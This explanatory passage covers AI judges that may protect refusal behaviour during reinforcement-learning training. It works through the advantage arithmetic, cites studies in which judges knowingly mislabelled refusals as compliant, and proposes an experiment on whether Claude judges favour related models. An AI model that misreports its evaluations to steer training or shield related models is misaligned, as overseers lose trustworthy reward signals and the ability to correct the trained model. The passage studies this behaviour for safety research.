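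A judge that protects a behaviour has a reason to treat answers differently. Suppose four of a policy's eight answers obey an instruction and four refuse, and an answer earns 1 if the judge labels it compliant and 0 otherwise. With an accurate judge, the obedient answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the refusals −0.5. If the judge instead labels refusals compliant 85.6% of the time, as Mythos Preview did, their average reward is 0.856 and the group's is 0.928:

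$$A_{\text{obey}} = 1 - 0.928 = +0.072, \qquad A_{\text{refuse}} = 0.856 - 0.928 = -0.072.$$

Training would still discourage refusals on average, but only about a seventh as strongly. Refusals would become more common only if the judge also rejected more than 14.4% of the obedient answers. Lynch and colleagues' transcripts contained only refusals, so we don't know whether their judges would reject obedient answers that often. The judges also didn't score several answers to the same prompt, as they would in this kind of training.

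Their experiment therefore shows judges knowingly giving false labels because of what they had been told about training, but it doesn't show how those labels would affect a policy trained on them. Kim and Choi trained policies on judges' hidden preferences, but they had given the judges those preferences, and the judges weren't knowingly approving bad work. None of these studies met all three requirements in a real training run.

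To test whether judges knowingly protect related models, a study could start with a policy that sometimes refuses and train copies of it on a Claude judge's scores, with human labels as a comparison. Some judges would be told that the policy was a Claude model, others that it came from a competitor, and others nothing about its origin. If judges deliberately protect related models, refusals should persist longest when the judge believes the policy is a Claude model.

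Anthropic may soon have more time to run such tests before a new model becomes a judge. In November 2026, the company said it would wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next generation, according to the Vietnamese news report *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* (An ninh Thủ đô).
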